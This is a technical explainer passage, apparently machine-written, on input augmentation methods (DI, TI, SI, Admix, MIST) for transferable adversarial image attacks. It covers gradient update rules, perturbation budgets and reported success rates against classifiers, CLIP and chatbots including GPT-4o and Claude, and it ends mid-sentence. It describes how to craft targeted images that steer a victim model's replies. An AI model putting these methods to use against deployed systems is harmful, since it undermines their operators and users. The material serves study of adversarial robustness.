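# Input augmentation in adversarial image attacks that transfer to vision-language models

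## What is a transfer attack, and what does input augmentation change in it?

An adversarial image is a picture with small, calculated changes to its pixels that lead a machine-learning model to a wrong answer, while a person sees more or less the same picture as before. To calculate the changes, an attacker normally needs the model's weights, which are used to compute the gradient, the direction in which to move each pixel to increase the model's error. Companies keep the weights of their commercial models private. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead calculates the changes on an open model, the surrogate, and sends the finished image unchanged to a different model, the victim. The victim sometimes fails too, even though the attacker never used its weights or gradients. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attribute this to different models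 learning similar decision boundaries around the same image.

Input augmentation is a way to make transfer more likely. While computing the adversarial image, the attacker repeatedly makes random changes to it, such as resizing or dimming it, and looks for a pixel change that still works on the altered versions. Researchers developed the technique on image classifiers and later began asking how much of the benefit carries over to models that combine images with language.

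*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists protective uses for adversarial images: hardening CAPTCHAs, shielding faces from recognition, and keeping pictures out of AI training. The person altering the picture often does not know which model will process it, so these changes also need to transfer between models.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim's answer is wrong in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the answer, or describes the content, that the attacker chose. Both work within a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The usual budget is 16/255, which means that the attack may move each colour value, stored in an ordinary image file as a whole number from 0 to 255, by at most 16. This is fairly generous. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*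 (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used 8 to keep the change invisible. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a larger budget made M-Attack, a targeted attack that works on random crops of the image, much more successful. Its success rate on GPT-4o was 26% at a budget of 4, 82% at 8 and 95% at 16. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 1%, 5% and 29%.

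### The update rule

Take a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a surrogate $f$. A loss $L(f(x),y)$ is a number that grows as the surrogate's output moves away from $y$. An untargeted attacker wants the image within the budget that makes this number as large as possible, and climbs towards it in small steps:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big),\qquad x_0=x$$

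Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, which has one number per pixel value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss falls.

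*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, gives the common settings as $\epsilon=16/255$, $\alpha=1.6/255$, and ten steps for an untargeted attack or 300 for a targeted one. Ten steps of $1.6/255$ add up to $16/255$, so in an untargeted attack a pixel changes by the full budget only if every step moves it in the same direction.

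Plain iteration can make an attack stronger on the surrogate but weaker on other models. Dong and colleagues compared an iterated attack with a single step of full size, using the classifier Inception v3 as the surrogate. The iterated attack fooled Inception v3 on 100% of images, against 72.3% for the single step. On a different classifier, Inception v4, it fooled only 22.8%, against 28.2% for the single step. They argue that the image overfits the surrogate because the iterated attack greedily follows the surrogate's gradient into a poor local maximum, which is specific to that model and has little effect on others.

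Their remedy was momentum, a running memory of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old direction is kept, and $\mu=0$ gives the plain iteration. The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Gradients vary in size from step to step, and dividing by this sum keeps a few large ones from dominating the accumulated direction. With momentum, success on Inception v4 rose to 48.8% and stayed at 100% on the surrogate. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs the augmentation methods on top of this momentum attack by default.

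### Averaging over altered copies

Augmentation leaves the step and the projection alone and changes only the gradient that goes into them. In place of one gradient at the current image, the attacker takes the average over $N$ altered copies:

$$\bar g_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{x_t} L\big(f(T_i(x_t)),\,y\big)$$

Each $T_i$ is a transformation, usually with random settings. The named methods differ mainly in what $T$ does: DI (diverse inputs) resizes and pads the image, SI (scale invariance) dims it, and Admix blends in a little of another image. TI (translation invariance) is a slight exception, since it smooths the gradient to approximate averaging over shifted copies with less computation.

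The attacker uses the transformed copies in this formula only to compute gradients, then discards them. The victim receives $x_t$ from the last step, at its original size and brightness. The attacker differentiates with respect to $x_t$, not the copy, so the gradient passes back through the transformation. If $T_i$ moved the picture three pixels to the right, the gradient moves three pixels to the left before it is averaged with the others. The budget applies only to the final image, so a copy can exceed it. For example, a copy at a quarter of the original brightness differs from the clean picture by far more than 16/255.

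Wang and colleagues point out that random transformations add variance to the gradient, and that accumulating the gradient over several altered copies reduces it. Some methods instead use $N=1$ with a fresh transformation at each step, so the averaging happens over hundreds of small updates. M-Attack, for example, takes one random crop per step. Without any cropping, Li and colleagues got the closest match to the target on the surrogates but the lowest success on the victims, which is another case of overfitting to the surrogates.

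The average can run over surrogates as well as copies. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses five copies and five surrogate encoders, which requires 25 forward and backward passes per step, or 7,500 per image over 300 steps.

### Three kinds of victim, three losses

So far we have assumed a label $y$, which only a classifier has. A classifier picks from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. Its natural loss is cross-entropy, $L=-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. We call this the label loss.

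A retrieval model such as CLIP matches images with text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. According to *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022), CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and mismatched pairs less similar ones. To find the caption for an image, the system ranks all candidate captions by how similar their vectors are to the image's vector.

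A multimodal chatbot usually contains an image encoder of this kind, often CLIP's own. A small connecting module converts the encoder's output into a form that a language model can process, and the language model generates a free-text reply based on the picture and the user's question. Because the reply isn't chosen from a fixed list of answers, the attacker's success depends on what the reply means. Partly for this reason, Jia and colleagues consider chatbots much harder to attack than classifiers.

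Feature matching gets round the missing label by ignoring the language model altogether. The attacker picks a target image $x_{\text{tar}}$ and adjusts the perturbation $\delta$ until surrogate encoders $E_1,\dots,E_M$ represent the two pictures alike:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(E_m(x+\delta),\,E_m(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The attacker hopes that the victim's encoder will also place the altered picture near the target, and that the victim's language model will then describe the target. How likely this is depends on how much the encoders have in common. Against a retrieval model, an untargeted attacker can instead push the image's vector away from that of its own caption.

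In 2023, Zhao and colleagues applied feature matching to chatbots in two ways. One matched the altered image directly to the target text. The other used an image generator to turn the text into a picture, then matched the altered image to that picture. On the surrogate, a version of CLIP, text matching produced a much higher similarity to the target text (0.570, against 0.302 for image matching). But image matching worked better on the chatbot MiniGPT-4, where replies scored 0.522 for similarity to the target text, against 0.443 after text matching. An untouched picture already scored 0.417, so text matching had barely raised the score. The team suspected overfitting here as well, and later attacks have mostly matched image to image.

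The output-text loss takes the opposite approach. The surrogate is a whole open chatbot, and the loss is the cross-entropy of the attacker's chosen reply, word piece by word piece:

$$L=-\sum_{k}\log p\,(w_k \mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},\,x+\delta,\,q)$$

where $w_1,w_2,\dots$ are the pieces of the chosen reply and $q$ is the question. Minimising it makes the surrogate more likely to produce exactly those words. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying*, did this with InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 as surrogates and single words as the chosen replies. The control over wording comes at a price, since every gradient has to pass through a language model with billions of parameters; 300 images took them about 24 hours on one GPU. The image may also end up tied to one question. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, use an attack that draws a new question from a pool of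 60 at every step, which is the averaging idea applied to the text instead of the picture.

### How researchers count a success

For classifiers, the attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that the victim mislabels or, in a targeted attack, gives the label the attacker chose. For retrieval, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) measures the share of originally correct matches that drop out of the top $k$ results.

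The simplest way to score an attack on a chatbot is to check its reply for a particular word. Cheng and colleagues count a success only if the target word, "suicide" in one set of tests, appears in the victim model's answer. This test gave no false positives on unaltered images for any of their 13 victim models, but it counts a paraphrase as a failure. Li and colleagues use a looser test, in which they label each target image by hand with several keywords ("kid, eating, cake"), use GPT-4o to do the matching, and report success at three levels, from roughly one keyword matched to all of them.

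*CLIPScore* (2021) introduced a metric that grades captions by comparing vectors instead of words. It takes the cosine between the CLIP vectors of the image and the caption, sets any negative value to zero, and multiplies by 2.5. Cheng and colleagues compute it between the victim's reply and the clean image, so a low score is good for the attacker. Zhao and colleagues use "CLIP score" for a different measure, which compares the reply with the target text using only CLIP's text encoder, so a high score is good for the attacker. *Chain of Attack* (2024) follows that usage. *MAA* (2025) compares replies to adversarial images with replies to clean ones, so a low score is good for the attacker. On Zhao and colleagues' measure, unmodified images averaged between 0.39 and 0.46 across the six victims tested, so a failed attack can score well above zero.

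Most recent work on targeted attacks uses a judge model to measure success. In Jia and colleagues' version, the victim model captions both the adversarial image and the target image, GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a success. Li and colleagues had earlier counted any score above 0.3. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a judge prompt in which scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean the same general theme with different descriptions, and scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean the same subject with details missing. On that scale, captions that share only a general theme can count as a success under the earlier threshold but not under the later one.

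So a success rate means little unless the test is known. M-Attack on GPT-4o scored 95% with the judge, 82% with the loosest keyword level, 54% with the middle one and 13% when every keyword had to match. The gap between untargeted and targeted tests is even wider. Liu and Lao collected 6,615 pairs of replies to clean and adversarial images from four open chatbots, at least one of which had also served as a surrogate. The attack disturbed 66.4% of the replies, but only 50 of the 6,615 pairs (0.756%) showed any trace of the attacker's content, and two of those contained it word for word.

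Comparing results across papers is worse, because several things change at once. AnyAttack, a method that trains a network to generate perturbations, succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-4o in tests by Li and colleagues, but only 0.9% of the time on GPT-5.5 in tests by Jia and colleagues. The later tests used both a higher threshold and a newer victim model, and it is impossible to tell from these two numbers alone which change mattered more.

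Comparing two rows of the same table, with augmentation on and off, is much safer, but the result can still depend on the measure. In Cheng and colleagues' results for one BLIP-2 victim, adding DI raised the word-match rate from 21.6% to 49.2%, which is better for the attacker. It also raised CLIPScore from 17.00 to 20.74, closer to the clean image and so worse for the attacker. The target word was "suicide" in one test and "unknown" in the other, so the measure may not be the only reason the results disagree.

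## How do resizing, shifting and dimming the image work as attack steps?

Researchers developed DI, TI and SI in 2018 and 2019 against image classifiers trained on ImageNet, mainly the convolutional networks Inception and ResNet. The success rates in the original papers are for those classifiers and give no direct evidence about chatbots.

The three methods share one piece of calculus. Write $G(x)=\nabla_x L(f(x),y)$ for the surrogate's gradient at an image $x$. Shifting, dimming, resizing and padding with black are all linear operations, so a matrix $T$ can represent each of them. The chain rule then gives

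$$\nabla_x L(f(Tx),y)=T^{\top}G(Tx).$$

The transposed matrix $T^{\top}$ maps the gradient at the altered image back to the original pixels. If $T$ shifts the image, $T^{\top}$ shifts the gradient in the opposite direction. If $T$ halves every pixel value, $T^{\top}$ halves the gradient. If $T$ resizes the image, each new pixel is a weighted average of a few old ones, and $T^{\top}$ distributes each new pixel's gradient among those old pixels using the same weights.

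### DI: random resizing and padding

People who train image classifiers often randomly crop, resize or rotate the training pictures to stop the network from overfitting. An adversarial image can also overfit its surrogate, so Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried the same remedy in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. They took their transformation, random resizing and padding, from a defence that uses it to disrupt adversarial images. They also tried rotation and flipping, but images made with resizing and padding transferred best.

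Their images are 299 pixels square. At each step, the attacker leaves the image alone with probability $1-p$. Otherwise, the attacker draws a whole number from 299 to 329, resizes the image to that side length, and places it at a random position on a black canvas of 330 by 330 pixels. Write $D$ for this random resizing and padding. The attacker takes the gradient of $L(f(D_p(x_t)),y)$ and otherwise follows the usual update rule, where

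$$D_p(x)=\begin{cases}D(x)&\text{with probability }p\\ x&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}$$

By default, each step used an altered image with probability $p=0.5$. The changes are mild, since the picture grows by at most 10% and never shrinks. One image has 11,439 possible versions, counting every size and position, but a single run samples very few of them. With the paper's budget of 15/255 and step size of 1/255, the attack takes about 18 steps, and on average half of them use an altered image.

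DI needs one gradient per step, the same as the attack without it. Xie and colleagues contrast this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), an earlier method for making adversarial images survive changes such as rotation. EOT averages over many altered copies at every step. DI doesn't, but momentum can partly make up for this by combining gradients across steps. Xie and colleagues set momentum's decay factor $\mu$ to 1, so old gradients keep their full weight.

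The results below use Inception v3 as the surrogate and 5,000 images that all the tested networks classified correctly. The last victim is a version of Inception v3 trained partly on adversarial images made using other networks, a defence known as adversarial training.

| Victim | Plain iteration | DI | Momentum | Momentum and DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 14.8% | 35.5% | 36.6% | 63.9% |
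| Inception-ResNet v2 | 11.6% | 27.8% | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.9% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 47.9% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 3.3% | 5.5% | 8.9% | 14.3% |

All four attacks fooled the surrogate on 99.9% of images, so DI did not lower the success rate there. On Inception v4, DI alone added 20.7 points to plain iteration and momentum alone added 21.8, but the two together added 49.1, more than the sum of their separate gains. This is consistent with momentum averaging out some of the randomness that DI introduces, although the experiment does not isolate this effect. The adversarially trained victim remained hard to fool even when the attack used both.

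The paper's headline result understates how much DI helped with transfer. On models from a 2017 competition in adversarial attacks and defences, momentum with DI had an average success rate of 73.0%, against 66.4% for momentum alone. But three of the six models were also surrogates, which both attacks fooled more than 90% of the time. On the other three, which were the top defence entries, adding DI raised the average from 35.7% to 51.4%.

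In tests with six surrogates at once, raising the probability $p$ from 0 to 1 increased success on the victim, a held-out seventh network, but reduced it on the surrogates. At $p=1$, the surrogates never receive the exact image that the attacker will send. Xie and colleagues recommended $p=1$ against an entirely unfamiliar victim and a moderate value when the victim might resemble one of the surrogates.

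That advice may not hold for every surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) varied $p$ for different surrogates, kept everything else fixed, and tested the images on four ImageNet classifiers. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, going from $p=0$ to $p=1$ raised average success from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered average success from 76.0% to 65.7%. They cautiously suggest that the gradients of adversarially trained surrogates contain little noise for DI to average away, so the distortion has no compensating benefit. Even at $p=1$, the adversarially trained surrogate still had a higher average success rate than the ordinary one.

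The DI in those experiments also differed from the original. Jiang and Chen shrink the image to a fraction of its original side length (0.9 in their main tests), then pad it back to its original size. This keeps the input at the size the surrogate expects, but shrinking discards fine detail, whereas the original DI only enlarged the image. When they tested the two parts separately, resizing had about four times the effect of the random shift that comes with the padding. Transformations reported as "DI" in different papers may therefore have quite different effects.

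### TI: many shifts for the price of one gradient

In DI, the picture shifts only as a by-product of the padding. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) made shifting the whole method in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, which aimed to fool classifiers with defences. They compared heat maps of the image regions that classifiers rely on, and found that ordinary classifiers relied on similar regions while defended ones relied on different regions. They hoped that an adversarial image optimised over many shifted copies would depend less on the regions that the surrogate relies on.

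Let $T_{ij}$ move the picture by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, with both numbers running from $-k$ to $k$. The attacker wants to maximise a weighted sum of the losses on all the shifted copies:

$$\sum_{i=-k}^{k}\sum_{j=-k}^{k} w_{ij}\,L\big(f(T_{ij}(x)),y\big)$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1, and larger shifts normally get smaller ones. Done directly, this takes $(2k+1)^2$ gradients per step. For shifts of up to seven pixels, that is 225 gradients instead of one. The paper's shortcut has three lines:

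$$\begin{aligned}\nabla_x\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}L\big(f(T_{ij}(x)),y\big)&=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(G(T_{ij}(x))\big)\\&\approx\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(G(x)\big)\\&=W*G(x)\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the chain rule to compute the gradient at each shifted image and then shift it back. The second replaces the gradient at every shifted image with the gradient at the unshifted one, which is the only approximation apart from the treatment of the image's edges. The attacker then has just one gradient map to shift in every direction and add up with weights. The value at pixel $(a,b)$ becomes $\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,G(x)_{a+i,\,b+j}$, a weighted average of the gradient at that pixel and its neighbours. This is a convolution whose kernel is the grid of weights $W$. TI therefore needs one gradient per step plus a blur, which takes almost no compute by comparison.

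The approximation $G(T_{ij}(x))\approx G(x)$ requires the gradient at each pixel to hardly change when the image is shifted. Dong and colleagues justify it on the grounds that convolutional networks are roughly translation-invariant, meaning that they recognise an object wherever it is in the frame. To check this, they shifted 1,000 images by up to ten pixels in each direction and found that the average loss of four networks changed smoothly.

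That test measures losses, but the approximation concerns gradients, and perfect invariance of the loss would contradict it. Suppose that $L(f(Tx),y)=L(f(x),y)$ for every image and every small shift $T$. Differentiating both sides gives $T^{\top}G(Tx)=G(x)$. This means that when the picture moves three pixels to the right, the gradient moves with it, and shifting the gradient back returns exactly the one the attacker already had. The true average over all 225 copies would then be $G(x)$, with no blur. The blurred version would be correct only if the gradient stayed in place when the picture moved.

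*Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (Xiang, Su and colleagues, 2021) gives more suitable conditions. It assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the image, and that the altered images stay close to the original on average. The second condition is demanding, because a one-pixel shift can change the value of a pixel next to a sharp edge by most of the range from 0 to 255. It is probably safer to treat TI as a blur applied to the gradient, and to judge it by how well it works, than to treat it as a faithful average over shifted copies.

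Xiang and colleagues extended the shortcut to rotation and scaling. Polar coordinates locate each pixel by its angle and its distance from the centre, so a rotation becomes a shift along the angle axis, and a slight enlargement becomes approximately a shift along the distance axis. The attacker converts the gradient to polar coordinates, blurs it there, and converts it back. They reported that this takes about 99% less computation than EOT.

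### A worked example of the blur

Dong and colleagues tried three kernels: a uniform one, a linear one whose weights fall off steadily with distance, and a Gaussian one whose weights follow a bell curve. For shifts of at most one pixel, the linear kernel is

$$W=\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Take a tiny image of nine pixels with the invented gradient below, and treat everything outside it as zero:

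$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&4\\2&-2&1\\-1&3&-8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W*G=\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}18&21&20\\13&6&-3\\4&-7&-26\end{pmatrix}$$

For the centre pixel, the calculation is $4\times(-2)+2\times(2+2+1+3)+(3+4-1-8)=6$, divided by 16. The attack uses only the signs, so compare those:

$$\mathrm{sign}(G)=\begin{pmatrix}+&+&+\\+&-&+\\-&+&-\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{sign}(W*G)=\begin{pmatrix}+&+&+\\+&+&-\\+&-&-\end{pmatrix}$$

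The blur flips four of the nine signs. The centre and the bottom-left corner had weak negative gradients among mostly positive neighbours, and they turn positive. The two pixels beside the $-8$ had positive gradients, and its large value makes them negative. The signs used to alternate towards the bottom of the image, but now they form two solid patches, so neighbouring pixels brighten or darken together. Dong and colleagues observed the same effect in full-sized images, where perturbations became visibly smoother as the kernel grew.

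The flips make the step less effective on the surrogate. For a very small step of size $\alpha$, the loss rises by about $\alpha$ times the sum of each gradient value multiplied by the sign of its pixel's move. Using the blurred signs instead of the original ones lowers this sum from 26 to 12, because four pixels now move against their own gradients. The attacker loses more than half of the immediate progress but gets a coarser pattern that may transfer better.

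Real attacks show a much smaller loss of the same kind. In a single full-sized step with a 7 by 7 Gaussian kernel, TI reduced success on the surrogate Inception v3 from 79.6% to 75.4%, and also on the three other surrogates. Over ten steps with momentum, success was 97.8% without TI and 97.9% with it, so the later steps evidently made up for the loss.

### What TI achieved in its own paper

With Inception v3 as the surrogate and momentum as the base attack, adding TI raised success on the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 20.5% to 35.8%. Average success across all eight defended classifiers in the paper rose from 14.5% to 29.5%. These attacks used a 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel. Success increased with kernel size up to about 15 by 15, then levelled off.

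The shape of the kernel mattered too. Combining TI with DI against the same adversarially trained victim gave 32.6% with a uniform kernel, 45.2% with a linear one and 46.9% with a Gaussian one. A uniform kernel weights a seven-pixel shift the same as no shift, which reduces the contribution of the gradient at the unshifted image, the one the attacker will send.

TI's gains on undefended classifiers were smaller and less consistent, even with the 7 by 7 kernel that the team chose for them. Adding TI to a momentum attack raised the success rate from 47.1% to 52.4% on Inception v4 and from 46.4% to 47.9% on Inception-ResNet v2. The older network VGG-16 was an exception, with a rise from 50.3% to 63.4%. Adding TI to DI sometimes lowered the success rate. Images made on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 81.8% of the time without TI and 80.7% with it. TI was mainly a tool against the defences of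 its day, as its paper's title indicates.

### SI: the same picture at five brightness levels

Wang and Hopcroft (2019), with Lin and other co-authors, introduced SI in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. "Scale" here refers to pixel values and has nothing to do with the size of the picture. At each step, the attacker makes five copies of the current image, dividing the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and averages the gradients:

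$$\bar g_t=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4}\nabla_{x_t}L\big(f(x_t/2^i),\,y\big)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4}\frac{1}{2^i}\,G\big(x_t/2^i\big)$$

A pixel value of 200 becomes 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 in SI's five copies. If the attack has added 16 to that pixel, the added amount shrinks in the same proportion, from 16 to 1, so the perturbation keeps its size relative to the picture. SI uses the same five factors every time, whereas DI applies random changes. SI also has no shortcut like TI's blur, so it needs five gradients per step, or 50 over ten steps.

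SI assumes that dimming is a loss-preserving transformation, meaning that $L(f(x/2^i),y)\approx L(f(x),y)$. If the surrogate still recognises a dimmed cat as a cat, then dimming the picture before running the surrogate gives the attacker a second working classifier without training or downloading one. Wang and Hopcroft tested this assumption by multiplying images by various factors, and found that the average loss stayed fairly stable for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. Four of the five copies fall within that range. The darkest, at 1/16 or about 0.06, falls below it, so their test does not support the assumption for that copy.

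As with TI, the assumption can't be exactly true if SI is to help. If dimming left the loss exactly unchanged for every image, the gradient at a copy sixteen times darker would be sixteen times larger. The factor $1/2^i$ in the formula would cancel this, so all five terms would equal $G(x_t)$ and the attacker would do five times the work for the same direction. In real networks, dimming leaves the loss roughly the same but changes the gradients in ways other than this scaling, and any benefit from SI comes from those changes. A test of the loss alone cannot show how much the gradients change or whether the changes help.

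The factor $1/2^i$ also controls how much each copy contributes. If the gradients at the five copies were all about the same size, the undimmed image would supply 16/31 of the total weight, just over half, and the darkest copy only 1/31. The darker copies contribute more than this only if the surrogate's gradient grows as the image dims. The small weight may explain why the darkest copy does little harm despite falling outside the tested range, but the original results are not enough to tell.

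The open-source attack library torchattacks loops over the five factors, computes a separate gradient for each copy with respect to the undimmed image, and averages the five gradients before making a single update. It expects pixel values between 0 (black) and 1, so halving them darkens the picture. In software that stores pixels from −1 to 1, halving the values would instead pull every pixel towards mid-grey and lower the contrast.

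The original paper introduced SI together with a switch to Nesterov momentum, which moves the image a little way along the accumulated direction before computing the gradient. This lets the attacker correct the direction earlier. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the victim, adding SI to the Nesterov attack raised the success rate from 52.6% to 76.0%.

That figure can't be used to rank SI against DI because the two papers started from different baselines. Wang and colleagues later tested the methods under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Momentum averaged 38.3% success, which rose to 49.6% with DI added, 38.8% with TI and 47.9% with SI. These averages include success on the surrogate itself.

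### Using the three together

The methods act at different points in the calculation, so an attacker can use all of them in one step. SI makes the five dimmed copies, DI resizes and pads each copy before it enters the surrogate, and TI blurs the averaged gradient at the end:

$$\bar g_t=W*\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4}\nabla_{x_t}L\big(f(D_p(x_t/2^i)),\,y\big)$$

This still takes only five gradients, because DI and TI don't add any. DI can also give each of the five copies its own random size and position, so the average covers differences in size, position and brightness.

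Dong and colleagues combined TI with DI, without SI. They optimised each image on four ordinary classifiers at once and tested it on the eight defended ones. DI with momentum fooled them 62% of the time on average, and adding TI raised this to 82%. The rate rose for almost all of the defences, but for the one based on JPEG compression it barely moved, from 82.5% to 83.4%, because DI had already defeated it on most images.

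## How do image mixing and frequency changes work?

DI, TI and SI change the size, position or brightness of the whole image. Four later methods alter its content more heavily. Admix and MIST blend in other images, SSA (spectrum simulation attack) changes the strength of the coarse and fine patterns in the image, and SIA (structure invariant attack) transforms separate blocks of the image in different ways. With each of the four, the attacker averages the gradients of the altered copies $T_i(x_t)$.

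| Method | How each copy differs from the current image | Copies per step |
|---|---|---|
| Admix | A faint second picture added, then dimmed | 15 |
| MIST | Blended with a shifted picture in random proportions | 30 |
| SSA | Noise added, every frequency rescaled at random | 20 |
| SIA | Nine blocks, each with its own random transformation | 20 |

Each copy needs its own gradient, so ten steps require 150 to 300 gradients per image, compared with 10 for DI and 50 for SI. The original papers appeared between 2021 and 2023 and tested ImageNet classifiers at the usual settings. Researchers later used mixing against retrieval models and SSA against Google's chatbot Bard, but the success rates below are historical results for classifiers.

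### Admix: a faint second picture

Admix grew out of mixup, a technique for training classifiers that Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced in *mixup*. It trains the network on blends of two images and their labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x',\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)y'$$

If $x$ is a cat, $x'$ is a dog and $\lambda=0.7$, the network receives a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog, and is trained to output "70% cat, 30% dog". Mixup is meant to improve accuracy on new images. After 200 passes through the ImageNet training data, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 22.1% with mixup and 23.6% without it. Zhang and colleagues drew $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution, and with their setting for that network, about four draws in five give one picture more than 80% of the weight.

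Mixup, like the training methods that inspired DI, looked promising for attacks. In *Admix*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) first tried it unchanged, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The attack's success rate on the surrogate fell from 100% to 71.8%, while its success rate on Inception v4 rose only from 43.6% to 44.2%. They suspected that the second image took up too much of the blend and that its label added a gradient unrelated to the image under attack.

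A small calculation shows how much damage the extra label can do. Take an even blend of a cat and a dog, and suppose the surrogate gives each class a probability of one half. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's score (the network's raw output, before conversion to a probability) is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the label. With the scores in the order (cat, dog), the mixed loss gives

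$$\tfrac12\underbrace{\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12\right)}_{\text{label: cat}}+\tfrac12\underbrace{\left(\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12\right)}_{\text{label: dog}}=(0,\,0).$$

The cat term pushes the answer towards "dog" and the dog term pushes it towards "cat", so they cancel out and give the attacker no direction. This is an extreme case, but mixup training aims for exactly this "half cat, half dog" answer.

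Admix therefore keeps the original label $y$ and gives the second picture a small weight:

$$\tilde x=\gamma\,(x_t+\eta\,x'),\qquad \eta=0.2,\quad \gamma\in\left\{1,\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18,\tfrac1{16}\right\}$$

At each step, the attacker draws three pictures $x'$ from other classes and applies SI's five dimming factors to each blend, which gives the 15 copies. With $\eta=0$, the method reduces to SI.

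Suppose a pixel has the value 200 in the attacked image and 100 in the added picture. Admix produces $200+0.2\times100=220$ and also makes dimmed copies with values of 110, 55, 27.5 and 13.75. An even mixup blend would give 150. Admix's weights add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the undimmed copy is brighter than the original. The added picture has one-sixth of the total weight. It is a constant in the gradient calculation.

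Wang and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 by experiment. Transfer improved quickly as $\eta$ rose from zero and peaked at about 0.2 in most tests. They also tested the two design choices separately. Mixup worked better without mixed labels. Keeping the mixed labels but letting the original picture dominate the blend helped more, and Admix, which combines both choices, did best.

In the paper's main comparison, every method was combined with momentum and tested on 1,000 images, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The attack success rate on Inception v4 was 48.8% with TI, 64.3% with DI, 69.4% with SI and 82.6% with Admix. On an adversarially trained version of Inception v3, Admix reached 39.0% and SI 32.5%.

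Admix used three times as many gradients as SI in this comparison. Repeating SI's calculation would not have closed the gap, because SI uses the same five copies every time, so the average gradient would not change. A better control is Cutmix, which pastes in a patch of another picture instead of blending. Wang and colleagues ran it with the same procedure as Admix, and it transferred much less well. On adversarially trained victims, it did worse than even SI. So blending seems to matter, and the presence of another picture is not enough by itself. They hypothesize that a blend lies closer to the surrogate's decision boundary, where the gradient gives the attacker a more accurate direction.

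### MIST: larger shares and separate gradients

Two years later, Wang and Yin (2023), in *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability*, argued that the small weight on the other picture limited Admix. They expect an adversarial image to transfer best if it lies where the regions of several wrong classes meet, because a victim model with slightly different boundaries would probably still misclassify it. In a two-dimensional toy problem with three classes, Admix moved points towards such a meeting point but did not always reach it. A larger share of the other picture might move them closer, if the attacker could avoid the misleading gradient that mixup introduces.

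Their method, MIST, stands for "Mixing the Image but Separating the gradienT". It takes two pictures that are both under attack, $x_1$ with label $y_1$ and $x_2$ with label $y_2$, and shifts the second at random. It then blends them with a random $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.8, so either picture can dominate. Writing $S$ for the shift, the blend and its mixed loss are

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)S(x_2),\qquad \lambda L(f(\tilde x),y_1)+(1-\lambda)L(f(\tilde x),y_2).$$

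MIST doesn't add the gradients of the two loss terms together. It uses each one only for the picture it belongs to:

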